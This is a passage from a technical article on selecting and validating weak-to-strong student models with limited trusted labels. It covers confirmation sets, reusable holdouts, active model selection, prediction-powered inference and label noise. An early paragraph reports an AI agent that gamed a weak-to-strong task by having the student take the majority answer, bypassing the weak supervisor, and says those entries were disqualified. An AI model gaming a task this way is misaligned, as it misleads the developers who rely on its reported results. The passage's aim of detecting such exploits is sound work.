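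A single estimate that is off by about 6 points can still mislead a developer who hopes for a gain of 3. A small confirmation set may even give a less accurate estimate than a large selection set. When the loops had 256 selection items, the estimates they reported were slightly too high but had a typical error of 4.7 points, while estimates from 64 unused items had a typical error of 6.7. For a student with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points with 64 confirmation labels and 2.8 with 200.

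If the developer sees a disappointing score on the confirmation set and goes back to adjust the learning rate, the set no longer serves as confirmation. A second or third attempt can be allowed with only a slightly higher pass mark if someone else holds the labels. That person tells the developer only whether the student passed a mark set in advance, and the search ends at the first pass. The developer can then reach a third attempt only by failing twice, so the union bound has to cover just three students. For 95% confidence that the student's true accuracy is above 75%, using 200 confirmation labels, the pass mark is 80.0% for one attempt and 81.5% for up to three.

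A confirmation set drawn from the same source won't catch every kind of exploitation. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the student choose that answer without using the weak supervisor. This shortcut would work just as well on unused items from the same dataset. Anthropic found and disqualified such entries, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. A developer should also inspect what the training method does.

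### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets a developer consult a holdout set many times. It needs two sets of labels. The developer works freely with the first, while a program keeps the second hidden and compares each student's score on the two. If the scores are close, the program only confirms this. If they are far apart, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The developer therefore learns very little about the second set unless the score on the first is misleading.

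The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with $n$, the number of labels in the second set, as long as the number of students that overfit the first set stays below a limit that grows with $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that gives only yes-or-no answers and works for a wider range of questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began this line of work, and researchers have since tightened the theory.

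With a few hundred labels, the main obstacle is ordinary sampling error, which better theory can't remove. If a developer splits 400 labels into two equal sets, the difference between an 80%-accurate student's scores on the two sets has a standard error of 4 points. A threshold of 8 points would limit false alarms to about one student in twenty. But in the running example of 20 configurations, choosing with 200 labels overstates the winner's accuracy by only about 3 points, which would rarely trigger an alarm. Thresholdout is better suited to a team with thousands of labels and a very long search.

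### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method for leaderboards also limits what entrants can learn. The organizer publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed margin, only if the entry beats the entrant's previous best by more than that margin. With a 5-point margin, the published score can change only about 20 times, however many entries there are. The labels also become much harder to work out, because changing one answer out of 100 moves the accuracy by 1 point, which is usually too little to change the published score.

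Blum and Hardt prove an explicit bound on the Ladder's error. With 20 submissions, even the most favorable margin requires about 28,000 labels to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the published score is within 10 points of the best entry's true accuracy. With 1,000 submissions, it requires about 43,000. The Ladder can therefore handle a very large number of submissions, but its guarantee is of no use to a team with 300 labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a label requirement that grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. For an error of 5 points, that is 8,000 labels before including constants and logarithms, and the requirement grows further if an entrant uses several accounts.

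A developer can adopt the rule anyway, since it needs no extra labels and discourages reacting to small fluctuations. But a 5-point margin would also hide a real gain of 2 or 3 points, and Hu and Tang's results give little reason to expect that stricter acceptance leads to a better final choice. It seems more sensible to use the Ladder to limit the feedback an automated search receives, and to pick the final student by its full score.

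### Confidence intervals for the winner

A developer who can't spare labels for confirmation can widen the winner's confidence interval to allow for the selection. With the Bonferroni correction, the developer calculates an interval for every configuration, each wide enough that all of them contain the true accuracies at once with 95% probability, so the winner's interval is valid too. For a student with 80% accuracy and 100 labels, an ordinary 95% interval is the score plus or minus 7.8 points. With 20 configurations, the correction widens this to plus or minus 12.1 points.

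*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) narrows the interval with the zoom correction, which largely ignores configurations that had little chance of winning. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, the correction left six models that might have the highest win rate, down from nine.

The improvement is much smaller with few labels. In the simple version of their method, the lower end of the interval stays at the Bonferroni value unless some configuration trails the winner by more than four times the interval's half-width. With 20 configurations, that gap is 48 points with 100 labels and 24 points with 400. Only students that have collapsed would trail by that much. A fuller version can do better by using the correlations between the scores, since students scored on the same items tend to share errors.

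Zrnic and Fithian also compare their method with conditional inference, which corrects the interval by conditioning on the chosen configuration having won. These intervals are often extremely wide when several configurations have similar scores. A hybrid of conditional inference and simultaneous intervals usually gives the narrowest intervals if the scores are roughly normal and their correlations are known.

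All of these methods correct for choosing the winner from a fixed list of configurations, but not for designing new candidates after seeing scores. Even for a fixed list, using 50 of the 100 labels to choose the winner and the other 50 to confirm it gives a slightly narrower interval than Bonferroni, plus or minus 11.1 points instead of 12.1. However, choosing with fewer labels is noisier, which lowers the winner's true accuracy by about half a point in the running example.

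### Certifying that a configuration is good enough

Sometimes a developer only needs to know that the configuration they deploy meets a required standard, not which configuration is best. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a framework for this called learn-then-test. For each configuration on a fixed list, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true error rate is above an acceptable level. After correcting for the number of tests, they keep the configurations for which they can reject that hypothesis, and can choose among those by any criterion, including cost or speed.

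Farzaneh and Simeone write mainly about settings that can be changed without retraining, such as confidence thresholds. The same test works for trained student models because it requires only their scores.

Suppose a developer has 20 students and 300 labels, and requires 75% accuracy. With a Bonferroni correction, a student must score about 82% to pass, and the chance of certifying any student whose true accuracy is below 75% is at most about 5%. A student with a true accuracy of 85% passes about 93% of the time, but one with 80% passes only about 19% of the time. With 100 labels, the pass mark rises to about 87%, so the test would reject many good students.

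A few hundred labels are therefore enough to certify a student that clears the standard by a wide margin. The developer can also rank the students in advance without using the trusted labels, perhaps by their agreement with the weak labels, then test them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This lowers the pass mark with 300 labels to about 79%, but if a poor student ranks near the top, testing can stop before it reaches the good ones.

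If earlier scores on the selection set influenced which students are on the list, the developer can't use those labels to certify any of them and has to run the test on the confirmation set. If they test only the one student they have chosen, the 79% pass mark applies without correction.

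## How can fewer labels do the same work?

The label counts so far are for items drawn at random. But running the students costs little compared with asking an expert, so the developer can collect every student's answer to every unlabeled item before deciding which labels to buy.

### Labeling only the disagreements

Items on which two configurations agree don't affect which one scores higher, so the developer can use all the trusted labels on items where they differ.

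In the earlier worked example, A and B are 82% and 80% accurate and disagree on 10% of yes/no items, and A is right on 60% of the disagreements. For A to come out ahead 95% of the time, its 10-point margin over an even split must be 1.645 standard errors. The number of disagreements to label is then

$$m = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 65$$

The same comparison took about 670 random labels, of which only about 67 would fall on disagreements. Labeling only disagreements reduces the labels needed for McNemar's test by about the same proportion. An 80% chance of a significant result takes about 190 labeled disagreements, compared with about 1,950 random labels.

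For a disagreement rate $q$ and a gap $\delta$ in true accuracy, the formula becomes $m = 1.645^2\,(q^2/\delta^2 - 1)$. Because $m$ grows roughly with $q^2$, while the number of random labels needed grows in proportion to $q$, the percentage reduction in labels is largest for students that rarely disagree. The table compares the number of labels each method needs to rank students correctly 95% of the time.

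| Gap in true accuracy | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 65 instead of 1,350 | 270 instead of 2,700 | 1,080 instead of 5,410 |
| 2 points | 15 instead of 340 | 65 instead of 670 | 270 instead of 1,350 |
| 3 points | 5 instead of 150 | 27 instead of 300 | 120 instead of 600 |

The developer still needs enough unlabeled items to find the disagreements, about 650 in the worked example. The saving is smaller on questions with more than two possible answers, because both students will be wrong on some of the items they disagree on. The experts may also find disputed items harder and mislabel more of them.

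These labels no longer measure accuracy. On the 65 disagreements, A scores about 60% and B about 40%, far below their true accuracies. Multiplying the 20-point difference by the disagreement rate of 0.10 recovers the true gap of 2 points, but to recover either student's accuracy the developer also needs some labels from the agreements, weighted by how common agreement is:

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times (\text{accuracy on disagreements}) + (1-q) \times (\text{accuracy on agreements})$$

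A is right on 84.4% of the agreements, so its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 84.4% = 82%. With 65 labels on disagreements and 100 on agreements, the standard error of that estimate is about 3.3 points. Averaging all 165 labels without the weights would give an accuracy of about 75%. For a confirmation set, a plain random sample is simpler and nearly as good.

### More than two configurations

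A developer comparing many configurations can skip only the items on which all of them agree. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons among groups of four or eight simple classifiers. At least two classifiers disagreed on 21% of items on average. Labeling only those items identified the most accurate classifier every time, because all the classifiers in a group score the same on the remaining items.

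A larger group of students saves fewer labels. When 20 students split ten against ten on an item, 100 of the 190 pairs disagree, or 53%, the highest share any split can produce. If pairs disagree on 18% of all items, as in the running example, at least 0.18 / 0.53, or about a third, of the items must be disputed. Labeling only those items therefore cuts the number of labels by at most a factor of three. By contrast, the twelve fine-tuning runs from ImageEval agreed on about 94% of items, so they would need labels on only about one item in sixteen.

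The labels are also less useful for students that the developer trains later. Nobody labeled the items on which the earlier students all agreed, and a new student may answer some of those items differently. The developer then has to buy labels for them, so this method works best when the list of configurations is fixed.

Labeling just the disagreements also works only for accuracy and similar measures. Kuboyama mainly studies a measure for systems that answer the questions they are most confident about and leave the rest to people. It penalizes confident errors more heavily, so two students with identical answers can get different scores. Labels on disagreements alone settled none of the 108 comparisons under this measure. In 96 of them, Kuboyama could show before collecting any labels that labeling 20% of the items would not be enough to identify the winner with certainty. A developer who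 wants a student that can decline to answer should therefore expect to label many of the agreements too.

### Model Selector

Some disputed items are more useful to label than others. Labeling an item on which one student disagrees with 19 others mostly provides information about that student, while labeling an item that splits the students evenly helps compare one half of the group with the other. Active model selection uses the students' answers and the labels collected so far to choose the next item to label.

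*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces Model Selector, a method that needs only the models' answers.

1. Give every model the same probability of being the best.
2. Assume that the best model is wrong on a fixed share $\epsilon$ of items.
3. For each unlabeled item, calculate how the probabilities would change under each possible answer. Choose the item whose label should leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.
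4. Ask an expert for the label. Multiply the probability of each model that was right by $1-\epsilon$ and of each model that was wrong by $\epsilon$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the model with the highest accuracy on the labeled items.

On yes/no questions, the first item it chooses is the one that splits the models most evenly.

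Setting $\epsilon$ to the best model's actual error rate makes each disagreement shift the odds too much. If that rate is 10%, one disagreement multiplies the odds in favor of the model that was right by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the worked example, A is right on 60% of the disagreements, so each one should multiply the odds by only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which corresponds to $\epsilon$ = 0.4. Okanovic and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ without trusted labels. They treat the models' most common answers as true and pick the value that works best on them. They found that larger values tended to work better.

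Researchers tested Model Selector on 18 collections with more than 1,500 image and text classifiers in total. Every item had a true label, so they could count how many labels each method needed before it found the best model in every repetition. On the collection with the largest saving, Model Selector needed 94.15% fewer labels than the strongest rival method. On the ImageNet collections, it used 74% fewer labels than random sampling.

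When the goal was only to find a model within 1 point of the best, the maximum saving fell to 72%. The median saving across the 18 collections was about 43%, again compared with the strongest competing method. Model Selector needed more labels than that method on three collections, including 24% more on one where the data had changed since the models were trained.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) describes a similar method for models that write text. On 23 datasets, the method found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative, which for 17 of the datasets was the simple rule of labeling the items with the least agreement. On six datasets, this rule did better at first, for up to 16% of the budget, so it may be a good choice for a developer who can collect only a few labels.

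### CODA and its consensus prior

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method meant to save labels by starting with an informed guess about which models are good. CODA adds up all the models' predictions for each item and treats the most popular answer as provisionally correct. It then compares each model's answers with the consensus to estimate how often the model gives each answer for each true class. On a yes/no task, it estimates a model's accuracy separately for items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no.

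These estimates form CODA's prior, its starting point for calculating each model's probability of being the best. CODA then requests a label for the item that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. If the expert labels that item "yes", CODA raises its estimate of performance on yes items for every model that predicted "yes" and lowers it for the others. A single label therefore changes CODA's estimates for many similar items.

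Suppose a model's prior on yes items is equivalent to eight right answers and two wrong ones. A standard Bayesian update after another right answer would raise its estimated accuracy from 80% (8/10) to 82% (9/11). CODA adds only 0.01 of an answer by default, because Kay and colleagues found that smaller steps were more stable.

The CODA paper reports results on 26 tasks with over 3,500 models. Twelve of the tasks resemble a developer's search, where the candidates are 20 checkpoints from each of ten training methods. CODA found a model within 1 point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. The paper's claim that CODA reduces labeling by "upwards of 70%" is relative to the previous best active method.

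A developer can't assume 25 labels are enough, because they won't know whether their task is one of the easy ones. Kay and colleagues knew when CODA had found a good model only because they had all the true labels. CODA also failed badly on some tasks. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it switched after about 70 labels to a model that always gave the same answer. Kay and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced classes combined with biased models.

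They also measured each method's regret after each of the first 100 labels and added up the results. CODA had the lowest total on 18 of the 26 tasks but did worse than random sampling on four, and Model Selector did worse than random sampling on eight. The totals include early mistakes that a developer with 100 labels would never act on. Some of the differences may also be noise, since each result averages only five runs.

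### An independent test, and the problem of a shared supervisor

*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on candidates that are closer to weak-to-strong students. The candidates were programs, written by AI agents, that train image classifiers using a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. Many of these programs train on labels produced by a model. For six datasets, Lin and colleagues used half of a small label budget for training and the other half to choose a program.

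CODA picked a more accurate program than random sampling did on three datasets, by 2 to 5 points. But its choice was 1 and 5 points worse on two others, and 23 points worse on an object-counting task. Model Selector's choice was 2 and 4 points better than random sampling's on two datasets, about equal on one, and 7 to 10 points worse on three. Two older methods that draw items at random with unequal probabilities and then reweight them were about half a point better than random sampling on average.

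Lin and colleagues found that CODA and Model Selector can make a good choice with fewer labels but become unstable as labels accumulate, possibly because neither method reweights its labels to represent the whole population. Model Selector returns the model that did best on the items it chose. If those items overrepresent something one student is good at, labeling more items chosen the same way won't remove the bias.

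CODA's consensus prior may also be less reliable in weak-to-strong training. It works best when the models make different mistakes, so that the majority is usually right. Students trained by the same weak supervisor may share its mistakes. The prior would then rank a student lower for correcting them, just as scoring on the weak labels does.

CODA may also not select the items whose labels would show that such a student is better, because it treats the majority answer on them as probably correct. This is an inference from how the method works, as neither Kay and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested students that share a weak supervisor. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, disagreements among supervisors don't reveal an error that all the supervisors share.

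A developer can check for this problem by first labeling about 30 disputed items chosen at random and counting how often the majority was right. If it was right on only about half, the developer should not use the consensus as a guide. Model Selector is less vulnerable to the problem because it starts with equal probabilities, although it uses the models' common answers to set $\epsilon$. Sampling disputed items at random avoids the problem and still provides most of the saving in labels when the students rarely disagree.

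### Dropping configurations along the way

In a related statistics problem called best-arm identification, the goal is to find the slot machine with the highest average payout in as few plays as possible. One solution, successive elimination, plays the remaining machines equally often and drops each one once it is clearly worse than the leader. Applied to students, it has these steps.

1. Label a batch of random items and score every remaining student.
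2. Drop each student that trails the leader by more than chance could plausibly explain.
3. Repeat with the survivors until one is left, the remaining differences are too small to matter, or the budget runs out.

The number of labels needed to drop a student is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its gap to the best student. In the earlier example of 20 students, five have failed and are 20 points worse than the best, ten are 6 points worse, and five are good. To keep the chance of wrongly dropping the best student below 5% over three planned checks, the developer should require a lead of about 3.1 standard errors. Dropping a failed student then takes about 50 labels if it disagrees with the best one on 25% of items. With 18% disagreement, dropping a student takes about 480 labels if it is 6 points worse and 17,600 if it is 1 point worse.

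The savings from elimination depend on what the expert has to do. If the students write essays, an expert has to grade each one separately. Grading all 20 students on 480 items would take 9,600 grades, and dropping the failed students after 50 items reduces this to 7,450. On yes/no questions, one label scores every student, so dropping students saves labels only indirectly, because the remaining students disagree on fewer items. If the last five students all agree on 85% of items, the developer can skip labeling those items for the rest of the search.

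Kuboyama uses a stricter rule for a fixed pool of items, dropping a student only if no possible set of answers to the unlabeled items would let it win. If A and B disagree on 65 items and A leads 33 to 17 after 50 labels, B would still lose even if it won the remaining 15, so it can be dropped. This rule is valid however the developer chose the items, but it only shows which student is better on that pool, and the other student could still be better in the population.

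### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can also have a cheap judge, such as another language model, label many items, and then use trusted labels to correct for the judge's mistakes. This method is called prediction-powered inference.

To compare A and B, let $d_i$ be 1 if only A is right on item $i$, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise, as before. Let $\hat d_i$ be the same quantity according to the judge's answers. With $N$ unlabeled items and $n$ items with trusted labels, the estimated gap is

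$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat d_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i - \lambda \hat d_i\right)$$

The first term is the gap according to the judge, and the second estimates how wrong the judge is. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary estimate from trusted labels alone. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, if both sets of items are random samples from the same population.

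If $N$ is very large and the developer uses the best weight, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the ordinary estimate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $d$ and $\hat d$. Only the judge's accuracy on the disagreements matters, because $d$ and $\hat d$ are both zero whenever A and B agree. In the worked example, a judge that is right on 90% of the disagreements reduces the number of random labels needed from 670 to about 240. A judge that is right on 75% of them reduces it to about 500, and one that is right on 60% reduces it to about 640.

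The developer can combine this with labeling only the disagreements. This reduces the 65 labels to about 25 with the 90% judge and about 50 with the 75% judge, although these estimates are rough because they involve so few labels.

The saving is therefore small unless the judge is good at exactly the items that divide the students. The weak supervisor is an obvious candidate for the judge, but it may be right on only about half of those items, in which case it saves nothing. However, the correction makes it much safer to use a poor judge here than to use a misleading consensus as CODA's prior. If the judge is useless, the estimate is about as good as it would have been without it. (With very few trusted labels, choosing $\lambda$ from the data adds some error of its own.)

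The same method can make the estimate from a confirmation set more precise. Suppose a student is 80% accurate and the judge is right on 90% of yes/no items, with mistakes unrelated to the student's. Then 100 trusted labels estimate the student's accuracy about as precisely as 210 would without the judge. But if the judge shares the student's mistakes, it will mark those wrong answers as correct, and most of this benefit disappears.

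### Choosing among supervisors

Sometimes a developer has several weak supervisors and trains one student on each. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggest a rule for choosing among these students. It uses the weak supervisor's error and the misfit, which measures how much the student disagrees with its supervisor. Both are mean squared differences between numerical predictions. Under certain conditions,

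$$\text{student's error} \le \text{weak supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof represents each possible set of predictions as a point and squared error as squared distance, so the misfit is the squared distance between student and supervisor. Training moves the student to the point closest to its supervisor that it can reach. If the reachable points form a convex set that includes the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

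The rule is to choose the student with the smallest weak error minus misfit. Charikar and colleagues tested it on three datasets of molecular properties, with eight supervisors of different sizes for each. It picked the best student on two of them. On the third, FreeSolv, it picked the fourth best, which had an error of 5.0, compared with 3.8 for the best. On ESOL, where it picked the best student, the calculated upper limit on that student's error was negative. A squared error can't be negative, so the theorem's conditions did not hold exactly.

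This is weak evidence for the rule, because choosing the student trained by the largest supervisor would have given the same result on the first two datasets and a slightly better one on FreeSolv. The rule may not save many labels either. Measuring misfit takes no trusted labels, but measuring a supervisor's error does, and the developer could use those labels to score the students directly. The rule helps mainly when the supervisors' errors are already known.

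The rule also doesn't apply to choosing between configurations trained on the same supervisor. The supervisor's error is then the same for all of them, so the rule would favor the student that disagrees with the supervisor most, even if that student answered at random. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each student fits its supervisor as closely as it can, but a student stopped early does not.

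The theorem also doesn't cover yes/no questions, where a student can disagree with its supervisor by correcting an error or by making a new one. The student's gain in accuracy over the supervisor is the share of items it corrects minus the share it newly gets wrong, while the disagreement rate is the sum of the two. If a student disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of items, correcting errors on 15% and making new ones on 5%, it gains 10 points. If the shares are reversed, it loses 10 points with the same disagreement rate. The developer could find out which has happened by getting trusted labels for a sample of the disagreements.

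Li and Cai explain why a supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well its student will perform. In their linear setting, a student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors in two worlds have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. In a simulated group of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34.

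Li and Cai also warn against choosing the supervisor whose student improves on it most, since a bad supervisor leaves more room for improvement. In another simulation, they counted how many random trusted labels were needed to tell which supervisors had students that improved on them. As the group grew from 2 to 256 supervisors, the number stayed at about 100 to 110 when the supervisors were effectively duplicates, but rose from 175 to 749 when they were unrelated. All of these experiments used synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

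## What if the trusted labels are wrong, or come from easier cases?

The label counts so far assume that the trusted labels are correct and come from a random sample of the items the student will face. But experts make mistakes, and they often can't check the hardest items. Some of these problems only mean a developer needs more labels, while others lead to the wrong choice of configuration however many labels there are.

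### Random mistakes

Suppose the experts mislabel a share $r$ of yes/no items, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the items or the students. When two students disagree, a wrong label gives the point to the wrong one. The average measured gap is therefore

$$(1-r)\,\delta - r\,\delta = (1-2r)\,\delta$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong in the worked example, A scores 75.6% on average instead of 82%, and B scores 74.0% instead of 80%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. The disagreement rate stays the same because it depends only on the students' answers, so the noise in the measured gap hardly changes. The number of labels needed to rank A and B correctly 95% of the time therefore grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2r)^2$, where $r$ is the fraction of wrong labels. It rises from 670 to about 1,050 with 10% error (a factor of 1.6) and about 1,880 with 20% error (a factor of 2.8).

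A still scores higher on average as long as the experts are right more than half the time. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a version of this for any number of classes, assuming every wrong answer is equally likely. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, tested the effect on rankings by flipping its judges' labels at random in 1,000 simulations. The rank correlation with the original order averaged between 0.93 and 0.98, depending on the assumed error rate.

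When experts make random labeling mistakes, one label on each of many items is better for finding the more accurate of two classifiers than several labels on each of fewer items, as *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves. Random mistakes do distort the accuracy measured on a confirmation set, but a developer who knows the error rate can easily correct for them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 75.6% becomes (0.756 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 82%.

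### Mistakes that favor one student

Now suppose the experts' mistakes are systematic. Of 100 items, only A is right on 6 and only B is right on 4. If the experts wrongly side with B on two of A's six items, B wins 6 to 4. A then scores 80% and B 82%, the reverse of their true accuracies, although 98 of the 100 labels may be correct.

Let $u_A$ be the share of all items on which only A is right but the label is wrong, and $u_B$ the same share for B. The measured gap is then

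$$\delta - 2(u_A - u_B)$$

A 2-point lead disappears when $u_A$ exceeds $u_B$ by 1 point. Collecting more labels from the same experts makes the wrong choice more likely. B comes out ahead about 95% of the time with 670 labels and almost always with 2,700.

This can happen even if the experts aren't biased towards B. They only have to guess wrong a third of the time on the items only A gets right, perhaps because those are harder, and never on the items only B gets right. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* also proves that random errors are guaranteed to preserve the order of every pair of models only if they are equally common on all items.

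Mistakes in the trusted labels are more likely to matter when the student knows more than the expert. As with weak labels, the student then scores higher by repeating the labeler's errors than by correcting them. Label mistakes matter less when both of the students being compared are far below the experts' level, because most of the students' own mistakes are then on items the experts can judge.

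Items on which students disagree also tend to be difficult. In the example, the experts mislabeled 2% of all items but 20% of the disputed ones. A developer who checked the experts on random items would find them 98% accurate and might wrongly conclude that a 2-point gap was reliable. If the experts label only disagreements, a larger share of their labels will be wrong. This doesn't change which student scores higher on average, because a random sample also contains disputed items, in proportion to how often they occur.

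Harder items may still be worth labeling. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated experts who made more mistakes near the boundary between two classes, then trained classifiers on the items the classifiers were least certain about. On one of three datasets, these mistakes reduced the advantage over random sampling more than evenly spread mistakes did. On the other two there was no clear difference, and even with 30% of labels wrong, choosing uncertain items was no worse on average than choosing at random. But Uy used the labels for training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about using them to choose training configurations.

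### How often benchmark labels are wrong

Researchers have recently rechecked the labels of several benchmarks and found that strong models were often right where the label was wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. A panel of models flagged 363 suspicious items, and human reviewers changed the labels of 211. On those 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5 under the new labels. Some of this gain may come from the review process, since models chose the items and helped highlight candidate answers for the reviewers.

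Wrong labels matter most when a model makes few real mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked simple benchmarks on which leading models scored very highly. Faulty questions or labels accounted for between 0% and 93% of the models' apparent errors, depending on the benchmark.

Choosing items because models fail on them has a similar effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studies ImageNet-Hard, a set of images selected this way. About half of the best model's errors were on images that had no correct label in the benchmark. Accepting a second set of labels alongside the originals raised the model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%.

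Correcting labels has usually changed models' scores more than their rankings. On ImageNet-Hard, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original and corrected orders was 0.90, so about one pair of models in twenty swapped places. That is reassuring when comparing very different models, but less so for a developer whose best configurations are a point or two apart. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in an image. The original mistakes were unevenly divided between "yes" and "no" labels. Most rankings stayed roughly similar after the correction, but two versions of InternVL2.5 dropped to the bottom.

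A model may also score well because it has learned a benchmark's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags suspicious items with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty and each model's ability. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the method detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the scores.

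A developer can use the students' answers to find labels to recheck, for example where most of the accurate students disagree with the expert. But they shouldn't recheck only the items that their favorite student got wrong, because every correction would help that student. Rechecking a random sample of disputed items avoids this, especially if the reviewer doesn't know which student gave which answer.

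### When experts disagree with each other

For many difficult questions, nobody can look up the right answer, and the trusted label is one expert's judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) measured how reliable such judgments are for proposals in AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

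Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before discussion, the preferences agreed 53% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers reported after discussion and with strong confidence.

Neither step was enough by itself. Agreement was 59% for strong-confidence preferences before discussion and 49% for all preferences after it. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so it is uncertain by at least 11 points either way, and its difference from 59% could easily be due to chance.

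If two experts are each right with probability $a$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. An agreement rate of 68% would mean that each is right about 80% of the time, and 53% would mean about 62%. If the mistakes are also random, a developer would need 2.8 times as many labels as with perfect experts at 68% agreement, and about 17 times as many at 53%. These figures are rough because the confident researchers were probably more accurate than the colleagues they were compared with. Experts who share a misconception would also agree more often without being more accurate.

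Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently. More discussion may not settle these disagreements, and those in the last group may have no single right answer.

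The final benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and the estimated agreement with other researchers rose to 77%. But on 16 of the pairs, most of the other researchers' judgments went against the chosen label.

Filtering also changes what the benchmark measures. After discussion, experts had strong-confidence preferences on less than a fifth of the comparisons, and the required score gap removed many more comparisons. A developer who keeps only the items experts are sure about gets cleaner labels, but those items are probably easier than the ones left out.

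### Labels from easier cases

Suppose experts can check the easier 60% of items but not the harder 40%. A and B are now two different students with these true accuracies:

| Student | Easier 60% | Harder 40% | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 70% | 83.2% |
| B | 90% | 78% | 85.2% |

A is 2 points better on the items experts can check, but B is 8 points better on the harder items and 2 points better overall. More labels on easy items would only make the developer more confident in A. If the experts could label some of the harder items, perhaps by spending much more time on each, about 80 labels would be enough to detect the 8-point gap 95% of the time, assuming that the students disagree on 20% of those items. The developer would then weight the results on easy and harder items by how common each kind is in use.

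Weak-to-strong training may be especially prone to this failure. A weak supervisor probably makes most of its mistakes on hard items, so a student that copies those mistakes would lose little accuracy on easy ones. Choosing configurations by their accuracy on easy items would then do little to penalize overfitting to the supervisor.

### Does the ranking change on new data?

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak-to-strong reward models still work on data unlike their training data. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a weak supervisor and a student in the usual way, then tested the student on held-out items from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its category. Doing this with both Llama and Qwen models gave 24 transfers to a new dataset, each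 run with three random seeds.

The paper compares plain fine-tuning, the confidence loss, SEAM and ANCHOR. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons to help the weak model choose its labels. ANCHOR, the paper's own method, aims to keep the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model.

The rankings changed as well as the scores. When Qwen models learned from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the order of the four methods on one of the new datasets, Anthropic Helpful, was the exact reverse of their order on HelpSteer3:

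| Method | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 76.1% | 56.8% |
| Confidence loss | 73.4% | 57.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| SEAM | 64.2% | 67.6% |

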